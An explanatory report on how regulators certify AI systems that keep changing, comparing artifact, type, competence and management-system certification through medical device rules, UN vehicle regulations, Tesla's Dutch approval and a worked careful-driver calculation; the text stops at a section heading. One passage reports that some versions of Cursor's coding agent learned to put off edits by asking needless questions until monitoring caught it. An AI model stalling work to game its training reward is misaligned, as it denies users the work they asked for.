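# Certifying a Competence versus Certifying an Artifact in AI Regulation

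## What a certificate can be attached to, and how AI systems change

Certification is an independent party's confirmation that a product, a person or an organisation meets set requirements. Governments use it to decide which cars and medical devices companies may sell, which meters taxis may use and who may drive. They now also apply it to products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a study of how regulators can oversee such devices once they are on sale.

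Makers of AI systems tend to keep changing them. A typical change is retraining, which means fitting the model again, usually on newer data of the same kind. Whether an approval still holds after retraining depends on whether the authority approved one exact version, a design, an ability, or the company's way of working.

### Four things a certificate can cover

In the standard definition, certification relates to "products, processes, systems or persons". The definition comes from *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which until January 2026 was an association of the bodies that vet certifiers. For AI, two meanings of "product" need to be distinguished, because the word can refer to a single object or to a design with many copies.

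An artifact is one fixed version of a system, with its exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code and settings. Taximeters are certified as artifacts. Under the rules of Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, a tester confirms that each meter measures time and distance within the legal tolerance in the taxi that will use it, then fixes a seal that nobody can remove and put back. A broken seal voids the approval. After a fare change or a program update, the meter needs another test, which takes forty minutes and costs €90.41. Even an unaltered meter loses its approval when the owner moves it to a different taxi. An AI system approved on these terms would lose its approval every time it was retrained, however good the new version was.

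Type approval is an authority's permission, given before sale, for every product that matches an approved design, called the type. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* explains that the British procedure for cars combines tests on samples, a documented specification and a check that the manufacturer can keep producing vehicles that match. The agency does not test each car before it is sold. If the design changes, according to the agency's *What is CoP?*, the manufacturer must get the approval documents updated before it builds the new version. It must also have controls that keep unapproved alterations out of production.

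In software, an artifact and a type are nearly the same thing, because copies match bit for bit. The difference depends on how tightly the specification describes the design. A specification that lists exact weights covers a single artifact, while one that lists an architecture, a data source and some minimum scores could cover many retrained versions.

A competence is the ability to do a stated task to a stated standard in stated conditions, whichever version does it. A driving licence certifies a competence. The state tests a person once and then presumes for years that the person can drive, although drivers go on learning, grow older and change cars. The European Commission's *Modernised EU rules on driving licences and driving disqualifications enter into force* (2025) describes safeguards on this presumption, most of which member states must apply from 2029. They put novices on probation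 for at least two years, require at least a self-assessment of fitness at each renewal, and extend a ban for a serious offence in one member state to all the others. Under this model, an AI system would keep its approval after retraining until evidence showed that it had lost the ability. People who improve one driving skill do not usually lose another, but experiments are needed to establish whether retrained models deserve the same presumption.

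A certificate can also attest that an organisation's procedures are adequate. This is called a management system certificate, and many factories hold one under ISO 9001, the quality management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* states that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products", and that a certificate does not imply that a product is superior or that it meets any standard. Because the certificate covers procedures, retraining an AI system does not affect it as long as the company followed its own procedures, but it is also weak evidence about any one version of the system.

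Existing regimes combine these forms of certification. The Irish tester also checks that the taximeter belongs to an approved type, and the British agency will not approve a type until it has looked at the factory's quality system. For a system that changes, it matters which form of certification people have to rely on after the change.

### How an AI system changes

Retraining changes a model's weights. So does fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In both cases the maker produces a new version and can test it before deciding whether to release it.

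Learning in use shortens that interval, sometimes to almost nothing. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions people accept and releases new versions several times a day, while most of its competitors release one every few months. Cursor also releases a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, or about 1,750 versions a year. Some versions learned to put off edits by asking needless questions. Cursor says it caught this sort of drift through monitoring and changed the training reward.

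Learning in use can also make copies of a system too different to count as one type. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that if each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the copies drift apart until the same scan gets different answers at different hospitals. A regulator would then have to monitor every copy. Makers can sometimes prevent this by training all the copies jointly without moving any hospital's data, but many clinics could not afford the computing equipment. Joint training may also serve some groups of patients worse than a locally tuned copy would.

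Other changes come from outside the company that holds the approval. Companies build many different products on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. When a supplier replaces such a model, every product built on it changes, even if the product's maker did nothing.

An AI system can change while its weights stay the same, so a certificate tied only to the weights can remain valid after the system gets worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic tried to make its programming tool, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. Combined with other prompt changes, the line reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. It was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed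 the same throughout, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

New tools have similar effects, since a model that can send an email or run a program can do harm that a model limited to text cannot. Changes to the filters, alarm thresholds and human sign-offs that safeguard a model also have similar effects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, adds new users, new tasks and replaced sensors, and observes that the case for using a system can stop being valid without any obvious failure. The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats model updates, refreshed data and new tools as changes that can invalidate that evidence.

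A system's error rate can also change while the system stays the same, because the rate is an average over cases and depends on which cases arrive and on the right answer to each. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard terms. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases, as when a diabetes tool trained on obese younger men is used for older men who are not obese. Concept drift is a change in how the features of a case relate to the right answer, as may happen when a tool built to sort general admissions is used to sort the intensive care queue. New scanners or altered routines can have the same effect, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. Taximeters have this problem too. On some taxis, a change of tyre size makes a meter inaccurate even though its seal is intact, and NSAI then requires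 an adjustment and a new test.

### The update problem

Medical device regulators faced this problem early. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls it the update problem. Once a regulator has judged a system safe and effective, it must decide whether the maker may sell only the version it examined or also one that keeps learning. The FDA calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use, and "adaptive" if it continues to learn.

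If the regulator approves only locked versions, improvements stall. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) explained in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* why a maker might leave a mediocre version on the market. Another round of review takes money and effort, and applying to replace a product suggests that it has faults, which is awkward if the FDA then delays or refuses. In Europe, *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that rules designed for static devices may lead makers to freeze their models.

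If a regulator approves a system that keeps learning, it no longer knows exactly what it has approved. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to class patients with asthma as low risk because of a real but misleading correlation in its training data. Reviewers can catch such an error in a locked system before sale, but an adaptive system can acquire one afterwards. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) concludes that for robots that keep learning, each update needs approval, and that robot safety standards offer no clear way to do this because they assume fixed behaviour.

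In 2019, Babic and colleagues argued for continuous monitoring. They thought the choice between locked and adaptive systems missed the main risks, which were concept drift, covariate shift and instability (two similar patients get very different results). All three can occur in a locked system, so locking it does not give regulators the assurance they want. They urged regulators to focus more on monitoring how systems perform on new data, and less on plans, drawn up before sale, for how an algorithm may change. Gerke and colleagues made the same point by arguing that a hospital that adopts an AI tool is in effect hiring it, and that employers continue to assess their staff after hiring them, a comparison that treats approval as certifying a competence.

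A maker's own figures may not be enough to judge whether an update is an improvement. In an example from the FDA, a company retrains an alarm for unstable patients. The new version is as sensitive as the old one, gives no more false alarms, and sounds fifteen minutes earlier. But nurses who hear an alarm long before they see anything wrong may come to doubt it, and the ward could end up worse off.

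There is a strong case for monitoring AI systems in use, but the monitoring has to be able to detect faults. In a 2025 study, Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for 823 AI devices in the FDA's incident database, with more than 98% of the reports about fewer than five devices. None recorded where the event took place. The reporting form is also poorly suited to faults that show up only across many patients. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The model's estimates are far too high, but no single patient's record shows this, so nobody files a report. Even with better forms, monitoring would detect harm only after it had reached patients, and someone would still have to decide whether to release each new version when it was ready.

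Regulators have since relied on change plans, which Babic and colleagues wanted them to rely on less. A change plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and the authority assesses it together with the first version. Usama and Qadir (2026) note in *Where Did the Update Go?* that both the FDA and the EU's AI Act now accept changes declared in advance. The EU version depends on the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. This assessment is done either by the maker or by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for the work. A change that was not foreseen in this first assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, which is the use the maker specifies for the system.

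### The test update

This report compares these regimes using one hypothetical change, called the test update. The maker of an approved system retrains it on newer data of the same kind and changes nothing else. Before the retraining, the system gets 8% of cases wrong in every group and situation. Afterwards, it gets 7% wrong overall, but its error rate rises to 11% for one group or situation that makes up 10% of cases. This might be patients over eighty for a diagnostic tool, or rain at night for a driverless car.

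The rate for the other 90% follows from the average. If it is *r*, then 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × *r* = 7%, so *r* = 5.9% ÷ 0.90, or about 6.6%. In 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Errors before | Errors after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected group | 1,000 | 80 | 110 | 8% | 11% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 720 | 590 | 8% | 6.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 700 | 8% | 7% |

The harm doesn't show in the average because the group makes up only a tenth of it. A rise of three points in the group's error rate adds 0.3 of a point to the overall rate, while the improvement elsewhere subtracts 1.3. An overall rate of 7% is compatible with any error rate in the group from zero to 70%. *TRIAGE* warns that stable overall figures can conceal a decline among vulnerable patients. Real updates can change which answers are wrong more than the imaginary one does. After one medical fine-tuning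 that Usama and Qadir examined, accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers to those questions switched between right and wrong, with roughly 4.4% newly right and 3.3% newly wrong.

An average also depends on the mix of cases. In a hospital where the affected group makes up a third of the patients, the new version makes about as many errors as the old one, but more of them occur among patients in that group.

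Small test sets make the group's higher error rate harder to detect. With 1,000 test cases, only 100 come from the group, and the expected rise from 8 errors to 11 is one that chance could easily produce. Test set size can also determine whether a regulator reviews an update. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, forbids learning in use and treats retraining on new data as a major change, which needs a new submission, only if performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount. Suppose the maker compares overall error rates on separate test sets for the two versions. With 1,000 cases in each, a drop from 8% to 7% is not significant, and the company may handle the update itself. With 10,000 in each, the same drop is significant, and the company must make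 a new submission to the regulator.

The wording of a competence matters just as much. The test update easily meets a 10% ceiling on the overall error rate, but it fails when the same ceiling applies to each group, because one group's error rate is 11%.

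## Car software: numbered versions under UN Regulation 156

Carmakers now send software over the air to cars they sold years ago, so regulators have had to adapt a system built for parts that don't change after they leave the factory. Regulators kept type approval and added a way to number software versions. Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker first decides whether an update affects an approval, and the authority normally examines the update only if it does.

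### How type approval works

The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries belong to a 1958 agreement, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), under which members accept each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. The shared rules are the UN Regulations, each on one subject, such as steering or braking. The approval steps are much the same for every subject, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is typical. It covers driver assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver keeps watch.

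A manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority with a description of the type, documents on how the system works and a sample vehicle. The authority, or a technical service (a test organisation it has designated), audits the documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. If the type passes, the authority issues a numbered approval and notifies the other countries. Every car of that type then carries a mark with the approving country's number, which is 4 for the Netherlands.

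The authority checks the manufacturer's production controls before granting approval, and normally every two years afterwards. It can withdraw the approval if the cars stop matching the approved type.

A manufacturer that changes the vehicle type must notify the authority. If only the recorded details change and harm is unlikely, the authority issues corrected pages, known as a revision. If the authority requires more tests, or if the approval form must change, it grants an extension, which keeps the old approval number and adds a serial number. For a larger change, it can require a new approval.

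All this depends on what counts as a change of type. Under Regulation 171, cars belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. An engineer can check two brake discs against a drawing, but it is harder to say whether a retrained neural network has the same characteristics as the old one. Its design is the same, but its behaviour may differ in ways nobody has listed.

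### What Regulation 156 adds

UN Regulation 156 came into force in January 2021 and applies to vehicles that permit software updates. It requires a certificate for the carmaker and a type approval for the vehicle.

The certificate covers the carmaker's software update management system, its procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An authority examines the procedures, and the carmaker signs the declaration set out in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate, but if it merely expires, the carmaker's existing vehicle approvals stay valid. An FDA pilot with software companies explored the separate question of whether a good audit predicts good updates.

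The type approval covers how the vehicle handles updates. A technical service tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the carmaker has put its documented measures in place. For example, if an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It must also have enough power to complete an update before starting it. These tests don't assess how well the car drives with the new software.

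The regulation links software to approvals through the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN Regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. The carmaker defines each RXSWIN, which identifies all the software that contributes to the characteristics approved under that regulation. The carmaker also keeps a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration.

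Before releasing an update, the carmaker must assess whether the update changes any of the parameters that define an approved system or that the authority used to approve it. The carmaker must also check whether the update adds, alters or switches on functions compared with the approved vehicle. As part of this check, it must consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results "no longer cover the vehicle". It records its conclusions, the purpose of the update, whether it sought an approval, and confirmation that the update passed its checks. Authorities can ask to see these records.

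### One update to a lane-keeping system

Zastrow (2021) gives a worked example for steering software in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*. Zastrow was a certification expert at the carmaker Stellantis. Suppose an update to lane-keeping software changes how strongly the system steers. The cars on the road have R79SWIN 0023, under approval 00322, extension 00.

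The carmaker finds that the new software affects compliance with Regulation 79, so it sends the authority a new information document with the number 0024. Once the authority is satisfied, with or without further tests, it grants extension 01. The carmaker then informs the authorities that it may install 0024 on cars that are already registered, and it can tell owners that an approved update is available. Before installation, owners can see what the update is for and which functions it changes. Some countries may also need to amend the car's registration certificate. At the next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the number, usually through the car's diagnostic port, and check that the software is authorised.

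If the carmaker had found that the update did not affect the approval, it could have sent it out without asking the authority:

| | Update that does not affect the approval | Update that affects the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software files in the car | New | New |
| Carmaker's register | New entry | New entry |
| R79SWIN | Stays 0023 | Becomes 0024 |
| Approval 00322 | Stays at extension 00 | Moves to extension 01 |
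| Authority's decision before release | Not needed | Needed |

The carmaker must change the RXSWIN only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the number 0023 can run different software. The RXSWIN identifies an approved type, and the carmaker's register identifies the artifacts that belong to it.

An inspector who reads 0024 learns that the car's steering software comes under extension 01, if nobody has tampered with it. The evidence of how well the car stays in its lane is in the test reports behind the approval, not in the number, and those reports describe the version that the technical service tested. If the carmaker has sent out five updates since then without changing the number, the number shows only that the carmaker judged that none of them affected the approval.

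### Monitoring systems that change often

Regulation 171 requires an R171SWIN and compliance with Regulation 156. It also requires carmakers to monitor their driver assistance systems in use, and this monitoring matters more when the software changes every few weeks. If a carmaker learns of a crash in which someone needed medical help or an airbag went off, and the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds, it must notify the authority as soon as practical. The carmaker then investigates whether the system was involved. If the system was a likely cause, the carmaker must report any design changes it intends to make.

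At least once a year, the carmaker also reports the number of these crashes, the number of cars with the system, and the distance they drove with it active. The report includes how often drivers stopped responding and how often the system switched itself off. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must distinguish between the versions.

This is the closest the regulation comes to checking a competence, because the figures cover the system across successive versions. But the required figures are totals, with no breakdown by weather or time of day. An authority that wants more detail has to agree on it with the carmaker.

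Many of the driving requirements are also flexible. For example, a system "shall aim to" avoid collisions, and if it fails to avoid one in an assessment, the carmaker has to show that the system is still free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of manual driving in comparable situations. An overall level can hide a decline like the one in the test update, though it is a sensible way to judge a system that cannot be perfect. Systems that drive without supervision are covered separately by UN Regulation 185.

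### Registered cars and borrowed certificates

Type approval was designed for cars that are about to go on sale, while national registration law governs cars already on the road. In 2021 Zastrow noted that countries still had to align their laws to allow updates that affect an approval after registration.

In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a new version of Regulation 156 with revised rules on the RXSWIN. Experts have since had to work out what the new version requires. A paper summarised on the *UN R156* page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, concludes that a carmaker updating registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, except for systems it does not plan to update. The paper also proposes dropping a duty to declare every change of software version, on the ground that carmakers will declare versions under each regulation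 anyway.

Most older regulations have no place for these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add them to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. When the rules or the hardware for new cars change, the plan would also let a carmaker get a separate approval for software for cars already registered. If new cars get a better camera, for example, the carmaker could keep improving the software for the old one under its own approval. A carmaker could also keep extending the approval of a model it no longer builds. Regulation 171 already allows both. A UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and asked for a set of corrections to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session.

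The countries also disagree about whether to accept each other's audits. They recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but several delegations opposed automatic recognition of management system certificates in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Industry representatives replied that carmakers might need automatic recognition in some situations. In March 2026 Germany proposed requiring the authority that approves a vehicle type to be the one that issued the carmaker's certificate. It had found a case in which different authorities did the two jobs, which made assessment and enforcement difficult.

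Britain objected that these certificates cover a carmaker's whole organisation, so the rule would have huge consequences for companies that get approvals from several authorities. It also pointed out that ISO 9001 has no such requirement. Britain suggested that authorities accept each other's certificates voluntarily and exchange information, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, by May it had joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the subject. Germany's concern is serious because the carmaker's own assessment determines which updates an authority sees, so an authority that has not audited the people making that assessment is relying on judgement it has not checked.

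### Tesla's driving system in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Electrek (2026) reported that the approval rests on Regulation 171 and on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. According to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, Article 39 lets a member state approve technology that harmonised rules don't yet cover. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other member states can recognise it individually, and all member states vote on whether to admit the system throughout the EU.

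RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own, in more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe by cars with the system, and compared data from those cars with data from recent Teslas without it.

RDW published this account after Reuters reported that Tesla had given it safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data and had not relied on the company's information alone. Outsiders cannot easily verify this because much of the file is commercially confidential.

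RDW also raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents. In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had still not needed to intervene. This record is encouraging evidence about the system and its drivers together, but weaker evidence about the software alone, because an attentive driver corrects many of its mistakes before they cause an incident.

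The clearest example of how RDW treats a later version came on 3 November 2026. The original system let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in this margin to 10%. The margin now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives. It concluded that the existing approval still applied and needed no amendment, and it informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the approval.

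Politics probably influenced this update as much as engineering did. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), Germany had made the new name and the 10% cap conditions of its support in the EU vote, which may take place on 15 December. Finland recognised the Dutch approval a week after the update.

The November change was easy to judge because it lowered a speed margin, a restriction that a tester can confirm in minutes. A retrained driving network has no such setting to read, so testers can only find out how it behaves by testing it again. In April, RDW warned that the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not comparable, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Yet successive European versions can share one approval unless someone finds that the changes affect it.

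### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. No authority approves a car before it goes on sale or an update before the carmaker sends it out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards, and if it finds a safety defect, the carmaker has to recall the cars and fix them.

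In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, over Autopilot, its older driver assistance system. NHTSA had investigated for more than two years after a series of crashes and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added more warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

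This system lets carmakers deliver improvements quickly, including safety fixes that in Europe might have to wait for an extension. But the evidence that triggers a recall is often a series of crashes. The Autopilot case also shows that an update can legally count as the remedy for a defect before anyone has established that the update works.

### The test update on the road

Suppose the test update is a retrained version of an approved lane-keeping system. It performs better overall but worse in rain at night, and its functions, speed range and steering limits are unchanged.

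The update does not affect the management system certificate, but the carmaker has to assess whether it affects the approval. The hardest part is deciding whether the old test results still cover the car. Read strictly, they do not, because they came from a different network. The carmaker could interpret the requirement more loosely and keep the results on the grounds that the new network would pass the same tests. This looser reading saves time and money, and the better overall score makes it easy to defend. If the carmaker adopts it, the new version goes out under the old RXSWIN without any authority examining it first. The annual report will probably not reveal the problem either, since the required totals do not separate rainy nights from other driving.

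If the carmaker notifies the authority, the outcome depends on the tests the authority requires. If the authority repeated RDW's 1,000 or so test runs, with a tenth of them in rain at night, it would have too few rainy-night runs to tell the decline from chance. It would have to test rainy nights far more heavily, and it would need a reason to pick that condition out of many. Local knowledge can supply that reason. Just Auto reports that Finland's transport agency raised concerns about slippery roads at higher speeds and about overtaking on winding two-way roads when it assessed Tesla's system.

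In the United States the carmaker could release the same update immediately. NHTSA would have grounds to act only if crashes or complaints later revealed a pattern on wet nights, and by then the carmaker might have retrained the system several more times.

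## Driverless cars: safety cases and the careful driver standard

A driverless car has no supervising driver to correct its mistakes, so its approval has to rest on evidence about the software. No authority could test every situation the car will meet, so regulators have begun to ask makers for a reasoned argument that their systems drive at least as safely as a careful human. That standard describes a competence, but the evidence still comes from particular versions of the software, and under the UN rules authorities approve a type of vehicle.

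### What the UN forum adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country decides whether and how to write the Global Technical Regulation into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so has to tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United States has no federal safety rule for these systems, and NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

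Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter wait of roughly a month.

Both sets of rules cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed them for. Some of these systems hand control back to a person at the edge of that domain, while others never need a driver.

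### How a maker shows that its system is safe

In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

An authority audits the company's safety management system, which the company uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the driving system. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors verify that the company's safety policy covers the risks, sets out who is responsible for what, and describes how the company involves its staff in safety. Some proposed edits would make the guidance less demanding. "Effective communication channels" would become "communication channels", and one sentence would refer to having training plans instead of actively developing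 competence, although it is much easier to audit whether a plan exists than whether it works.

Tests take place in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Simulation is the only practical way to cover thousands of dangerous situations, so the maker must show that its simulator is credible. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance from spring 2026, described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lets the assessor choose scenarios in light of the maker's safety claims, including scenarios at the edge of the operating domain or outside it. People who take part in tests as users should resemble the expected customers and should not all be engineers.

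The safety case connects these tests to a conclusion through claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line performance metric. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that the car is at least as safe as a careful driver in one city at up to 60 km/h. A supporting claim might be that the car copes with other vehicles cutting in. The maker could argue that it has identified the kinds of cut-in that happen in the city and that its car avoids every collision a careful driver would avoid. The evidence would be traffic recordings, simulated cut-ins and track runs that check the simulator. An assessor can challenge each step by asking, for example, whether the recordings include winter, or whether the simulator reproduces spray on a camera lens.

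It is hard to know when such a case covers enough. The European Commission proposed guidance that judges coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and rules of the road together, because none of these is sufficient alone. The regulation also has gaps. In October 2026 Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

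Once the cars are on the road, the maker must monitor them and report significant safety events. Because crashes are rare, the European Commission has also been studying warning signs that accumulate faster. It tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using data from a large American study of ordinary driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These measures are promising for monitoring updates, since a new version that follows other cars too closely could be detected before it crashes. But the drivers in that study were human, and an automated car may crash for reasons unrelated to following distance.

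### What Regulation 185 approves, and what an update reopens

Under Regulation 185, authorities approve motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems", so each approval covers a vehicle type and its driving system together. A company that supplies one driving system for several models may therefore face several assessments. In October 2026 Britain and its approval agency set out how authorities might instead approve the driving system as a separate unit, as they do with tyres and lamps. This would avoid repeated work, but it could leave the supplier and the carmaker unsure which of them is legally responsible, and a supplier might withhold information that the carmaker needs.

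The authority approves a type, but relies on evidence tied more closely to a particular version. Under a proposal for the guidance, if the system contributes to a crash during testing, the maker would have to show before approval how it dealt with the causes in the final system, so the authority would be judging a finished version.

After approval, carmakers handle software updates through the approval extensions and software identification numbers they already use. When a maker seeks a separate approval for software in cars already registered, authorities should avoid duplicating tests where possible, according to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. This makes sense for a brake controller with one altered setting, but when a driving network has been retrained, someone has to decide which of the old tests don't need repeating.

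The countries seem to have adopted the regulation without agreeing how large a change must be before an authority reviews the system again. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for future work.

In November 2025 Britain proposed deleting a paragraph on the validation of software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), the paragraph should already have been removed when the group approved Britain's own October draft provisions on cyber security and software updates. The drafting record shows an editorial correction rather than a dispute, with no sign that any country wanted to keep the paragraph.

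A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would change much more. Companies would have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cyber security and updates. It would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. Because authorities would regulate these processes, they would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Safety fixes would reach cars sooner, but the public would depend on the maker's own tests of each new version, and an authority would have approved only how the maker runs them.

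### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157 already contains a version of the careful driver standard that anyone can calculate. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a lane and let the person in the driving seat look away, provided they take over when asked. The regulation describes how a competent and careful human would respond when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal an obstacle, and when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If this model driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system is expected to avoid it too.

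For a cut-in, timing starts when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which is as far as drivers normally wander. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, on a road with good grip.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The automated car is closing the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. A model driver in its place would use up the gap as follows:

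| Stage | Time | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

For a closing speed *v* and full braking deceleration *a*, the gap needed to avoid a crash is 1.75*v* − 0.06*a* + (*v* − 0.3*a*)² ÷ 2*a*, provided that the cars are still closing when braking reaches full force. If the gap is 11 metres when timing starts, the model driver stops closing with about a metre to spare, so an automated car that crashes has failed. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car while travelling about 18 km/h faster than it, so a crash does not show that the automated system is worse than a careful human.

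This calculation does not depend on the automated car's software. A tester can put the March and September versions through the same cut-in at 11 metres and compare both with the same careful driver, even if the versions have different weights or designs. In this narrow sense the regulation specifies a competence, precisely enough that a retrained system can be tested again in an afternoon of simulation.

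The model is precise because it leaves things out. The braking figure is for a road with good grip. If a wet road halved the available braking, the gap needed in this example would grow from 10 metres to about 12, and perceiving the risk might take longer in the dark. The model also doesn't cover a cyclist hidden by a van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Regulation 185 has to cover all of these, so it uses the careful driver as a general comparator. Proposed guidance quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks makers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and treats no approach as better than another. A maker might build a reference driver from data on human driving, or define careful behaviour directly. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, but it lets two companies measure themselves against different careful drivers.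 It also makes successive versions harder to compare if a company changes its reference driver between them. To find out whether an update preserved the ability, an authority would have to insist on the same reference driver for both versions.

### Britain's authorised companies

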